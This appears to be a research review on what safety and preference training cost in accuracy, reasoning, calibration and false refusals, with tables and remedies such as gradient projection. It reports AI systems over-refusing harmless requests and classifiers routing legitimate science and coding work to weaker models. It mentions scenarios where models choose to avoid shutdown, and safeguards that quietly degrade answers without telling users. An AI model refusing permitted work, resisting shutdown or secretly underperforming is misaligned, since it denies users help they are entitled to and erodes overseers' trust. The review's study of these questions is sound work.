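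These definitions suit different purposes. A company deciding whether to replace an old model with a new one mainly needs to compare 60 with 61. A researcher who wants to know whether preference optimisation teaches habits that harm conversations needs the matched copy. Since preference optimisation and safety training may have different effects, the researcher would ideally have one copy trained without the first and another trained without the second.

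Safety also has to be measured in conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges, so two models that are equally safe on single requests may not be equally safe after fifty messages. Each task also needs several runs, since an average of 61 doesn't show how reliable the model is.

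## What safety and preference training have been found to cost

Researchers have found that alignment training can lower accuracy, weaken reasoning and make a model refuse harmless requests. The size of these effects varies greatly with the training examples and the starting model. Researchers measured them almost entirely on single requests, and none of the main studies compared performance on multi-turn tasks before and after training.

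### Accuracy on standard tests

The best-known early losses come from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning against a reward model lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. To reduce the losses, they continued some pretraining at the same time, by adding the term

γ · E[log π(x)]

to the objective. Here x is text from the pretraining data and γ sets the weight of the term. The policy then has to stay good at predicting ordinary text while it learns to write replies that raters prefer. This worked better than a stronger KL penalty, but translation and some reading comprehension scores stayed below GPT-3's.

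Bai and colleagues found that preference training lowered small models' scores on many tests, but their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on questions given without examples and did about as well as before on questions given with them. These models are too old to be a guide to how much a current one would lose, but the results show that a loss isn't inevitable.

More recent results suggest that safety training reduces general knowledge less than some other abilities. Sun and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct two stages of safety training, fine-tuning and then DPO. Its score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell only from 73.5 to 72.1. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether replies obey explicit instructions such as a word limit, fell from 64.3 to 51.9. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 43.3. Such a loss could matter a good deal in conversation,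 where each message may add another instruction, but IFEval doesn't test that.

### Reasoning

Reasoning models can lose much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. They tried two sets of examples, SafeChain and DirectRefusal. SafeChain examples include long reasoning before the reply, while DirectRefusal examples all use the same few words of reasoning, followed by a refusal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three mathematics and science tests and the percentage of harmful answers to dangerous questions.

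| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training. That isn't very surprising, since every example taught it to think briefly. SafeChain harmed reasoning less, but it also reduced harmful answers less.

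Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results for two other models support this conclusion less clearly. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only one point, or two questions out of 198. A third model, LIMO, dropped eight points and became no safer. The researchers suspected that the DeepSeek model's score fell so little because a related model had written the SafeChain examples, so their style was familiar.

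A later experiment supports this. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the safety examples in its own words before it was trained on them. The model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge tests before safety training. The table gives its average afterwards.

| Safety examples | Original wording | Model's own wording |
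|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 |

The rewritten examples made the model nearly as safe as the originals did. On three sets of harmful requests, the average share of safe replies was at most about three points lower. Much of the original loss therefore came from the examples' wording rather than from learning to refuse, although rewriting may also have made some of the reasoning longer, which could have helped. Even with the rewritten examples, the model lost between 9 and 16 points.

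Losses are smaller in some newer work. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three DeepSeek models using reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for recognising a harmful request, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering something useful. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while the other two models' averages rose by 0.5 and 1.5 points.

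The paper slightly overstates its result when it describes the tax as effectively eliminated, since the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The method trains on ordinary reasoning problems alongside the safety examples, which could hide some damage from the safety training.

The same 7-billion-parameter model lost only 4 points in this comparison after ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1, whereas s1.1-7B lost 17. The tests and training settings also differed, but a gap this large is a good reason not to quote a single figure for the loss from safety training.

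### Calibration and variety

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF performed better on unfamiliar inputs than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, but gave much less varied replies to the same prompt.

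Preference training can cause both the loss of calibration and the loss of variety in the same way. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these match their chances of being right. If raters choose A 60% of the time, the reward model should score A about 0.41 higher than B. If the KL penalty has a weight (β) of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by about 58, which raises its probability to 99%. The model is now overconfident, because A is still right only 60% of the time, and it has almost stopped producing B.

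Verifiable rewards can reduce variety too, as Liu, Wang and colleagues found with models that kept repeating rejected answers.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. *SAVeR²* compares several methods on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests refused, averaged over three tests, and the percentage of harmful requests that received safe replies.

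| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7 | 97.1 |
| SAVeR², no harmless examples | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22.3 | 96.0 |

Including harmless requests in the training more than halved false refusals but lowered safety by about three points. The final false refusal rate was still nearly five times that of the untrained model. The model still refused 39% of requests on one test, which comes from the same collection as the harmless training examples.

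These tests use requests chosen to look suspicious, so the rates for everyday requests should be much lower. If 50 out of 1,000 such requests were really harmful, the figures above imply that SAVeR² with harmless examples would prevent about 22 unsafe replies and add about 168 needless refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the 22 replies would be.

### Why training for one aim damages another

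One explanation for these losses is that a model uses the same weights for many purposes, so an update that improves safety can overwrite something useful. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss, which is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that loss fastest. Training moves the weights a small distance η in the opposite direction. If g_r is the gradient of the loss on some other ability, that loss changes by approximately

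−η⟨g_r, g_s⟩,

where ⟨g_r, g_s⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. When it is negative, the gradients conflict, and the safety update makes the other ability worse.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_s = (3, −1) and g_r = (0, 2). The inner product is −2, all of it from the second weight, so a step with η = 0.1 raises the loss on the other ability by about 0.2.

Overwriting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could explain why unfamiliar wording does more damage, since learning that wording probably requires larger changes to the weights. But the damage could also be greater because the model learns to imitate short, formulaic reasoning.

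There is also some evidence that refusal is fairly separate from knowledge and reasoning. Ulurmak and Kurban review studies that trace refusal to a few components in particular models. They caution that this doesn't mean that all of safety is a removable filter, and they see no reason to assume that safety training must reduce a model's abilities.

### Averaging, projection and smaller updates

If conflicting updates cause the damage, developers can try to undo part of them afterwards or prevent them during training. The simplest remedy is to average the weights from before and after training:

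θ = (1 − a) · θ_before + a · θ_after,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that averaging worked better than the other remedies they tried. A slight loss remained.

Gradient projection instead removes the conflicting part of each update. In *SAVeR²*, the corrected safety gradient is

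g_s − (min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r.

In the example with two weights, this turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). The update still changes the first weight but no longer harms the other ability. If the gradients don't conflict, the formula leaves the update unchanged. Sun and colleagues use a stricter version that removes any part of the safety gradient that lies along the gradients for selected general abilities, whether it would help or harm them.

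They compared this with other remedies. One resembles InstructGPT's and adds ordinary examples to the safety data. Another, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the smallest such addition has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The table gives scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning and DPO.

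| Training | Safety (StrongREJECT) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 |
| Safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 0.5 |
| With weight averaging | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 1.6 |
| With ordinary examples | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 3.5 |
| With LoRA | 100.0 | 29.4 | 64.8 | 0.0 |
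| With gradient projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 3.0 |

Averaging recovered about 69% of the loss in following instructions but gave up 44% of the safety gain, so it partly reversed the training. Projection did much better here, with almost no loss in following instructions and no loss of safety, though knowledge fell by 2.9 points. Its advantage was less clear with Llama, where the IFEval score was 57.7 after projection and 62.1 after averaging, compared with 67.3 originally.

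The paper's main figure for Qwen is a rise in "average performance gain" from 34.0% to 42.7%. This measure averages the percentage change on ten tests, which gives great weight to tests with low starting scores. About 86% of the rise comes from SimpleQA, where the model's correct answers rose from 0.5% to 3.0% of questions. The individual test scores are better evidence that projection works.

In one setting, projection also took longer than ordinary fine-tuning, at 2 hours 56 minutes compared with 1 hour 49 minutes. Mixing in ordinary examples took just over 4 hours.

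LoRA did badly in this comparison, but *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that using it to fine-tune reasoning models on refusals made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The training was different, since the poor result came after fine-tuning and DPO together, but keeping the update small evidently isn't enough if it changes the wrong things.

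Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, try to choose which parts to change. They look at attention heads, the many small units that carry out attention in parallel. Each head h gets a conflict score

C(h) = ½(1 − cos(g_s, g_r)) · exp(H_r − H_s),

where the gradients are those for the head's own weights. The first factor is 0 if the two gradients point the same way and 1 if they are opposed. H_r and H_s are rankings from 0 to 1 of how much switching off the head affects general ability and safety. Suppose the first factor is 0.6. A head with H_r at 0.9 and H_s at 0.2 scores about 1.2, and one with the rankings reversed scores about 0.3. The second head is the better one to train.

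They divided the heads into four equal groups by this score and trained one group at a time with LoRA. The table gives average scores on four tests of general ability and three of safety.

| Heads trained | Llama, general | Llama, safety | Qwen, general | Qwen, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 |
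| Quarter with most conflict | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 |
| Quarter with least conflict | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 |

Training only the quarter of heads with the least conflict reduced the loss from 29.3 points to 4.8 for Llama and from 27.0 to 3.6 for Qwen. Most of this improvement came from training fewer heads, since training a random quarter did nearly as well. Choosing the heads by conflict reduced the loss by about three more points. For Qwen, training fewer heads also reduced the gain in safety.

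The large losses from training all heads may be partly due to a change in how the models write out solutions. Qwen's score on school mathematics, where it has to write out an answer, fell from 91.0 to 24.2, but its score on MMLU, where it only has to pick an option, fell by less than a point.

Both projection and choosing which heads to change protect only the abilities that researchers measure. When Sun and colleagues used only examples of helpful replies to decide what to protect, the SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.9, compared with 3.2 when they used examples about truthfulness. Cai and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU questions, so a head that mainly helps a model find details in a long conversation could look harmless to change. Adding multi-turn tasks to the reference examples would be a natural next step.

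### Adding alignment data during pretraining

Developers could also start in pretraining, so that later training has less to change. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added synthetic documents to the pretraining data of some, making up about 1% of that data. The documents included stories, news articles and research papers about AI systems that face a tempting bad option, such as avoiding shutdown, and choose a good one.

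The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. A model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without the documents and 9% of the time with them. The documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

The difference persisted after both models went through the same fine-tuning and DPO. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them.

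Average scores on seven tests of ability were 2 to 4 points lower with the added documents. The largest drop was on a test of physical common sense, where including the documents throughout pretraining lowered accuracy from 66% to 55%. Adding them only in the last 1% of training lowered scores by about 2 points and kept most of the benefit. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

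This method addresses a different problem from most of the safety training above, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Every scenario was also a single question with two options, so it is unknown whether a model that chooses well there would still do so after a long conversation with a persistent user.

### The cost of safeguards around a model

Companies can also restrict a model without retraining it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic describes classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests to Claude Fable 5 for signs of misuse. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that seemed intended to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would flag some harmless requests, and at launch it sent most biology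 and chemistry requests to the weaker model.

These fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic reports that in the other sessions, Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Some users are affected much more than average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

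Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One includes the weaker model's answers and is closer to what users get. The other counts every refusal as a failure and shows how much of Fable 5's own ability is unavailable to them.

Anthropic has since introduced a classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. But in August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic did this by rewriting the rules for what the classifier allows, and that the fallback model is now Opus 5.

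False alarms matter more in long conversations because they have more chances to occur. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of a user's messages, independently of one another, a conversation with 10 messages has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 50 messages has about a 22% chance. After a false alarm, a different model may take over partway through a task, and Constantin mentions users whose sessions stopped altogether.

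In one Anthropic test of the safeguards, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get help with a simple hacking task, and Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public models. The test didn't measure how much help ordinary users lose because of the safeguards in conversations of similar length.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes Fable 5's launch documentation on safeguards that users couldn't see. When users asked for help building advanced language models, Anthropic reduced the model's effectiveness, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity, without switching to another model or notifying them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of developers. Ready objects that a developer who gets bad advice can't tell whether the model made a mistake or a safeguard interfered.
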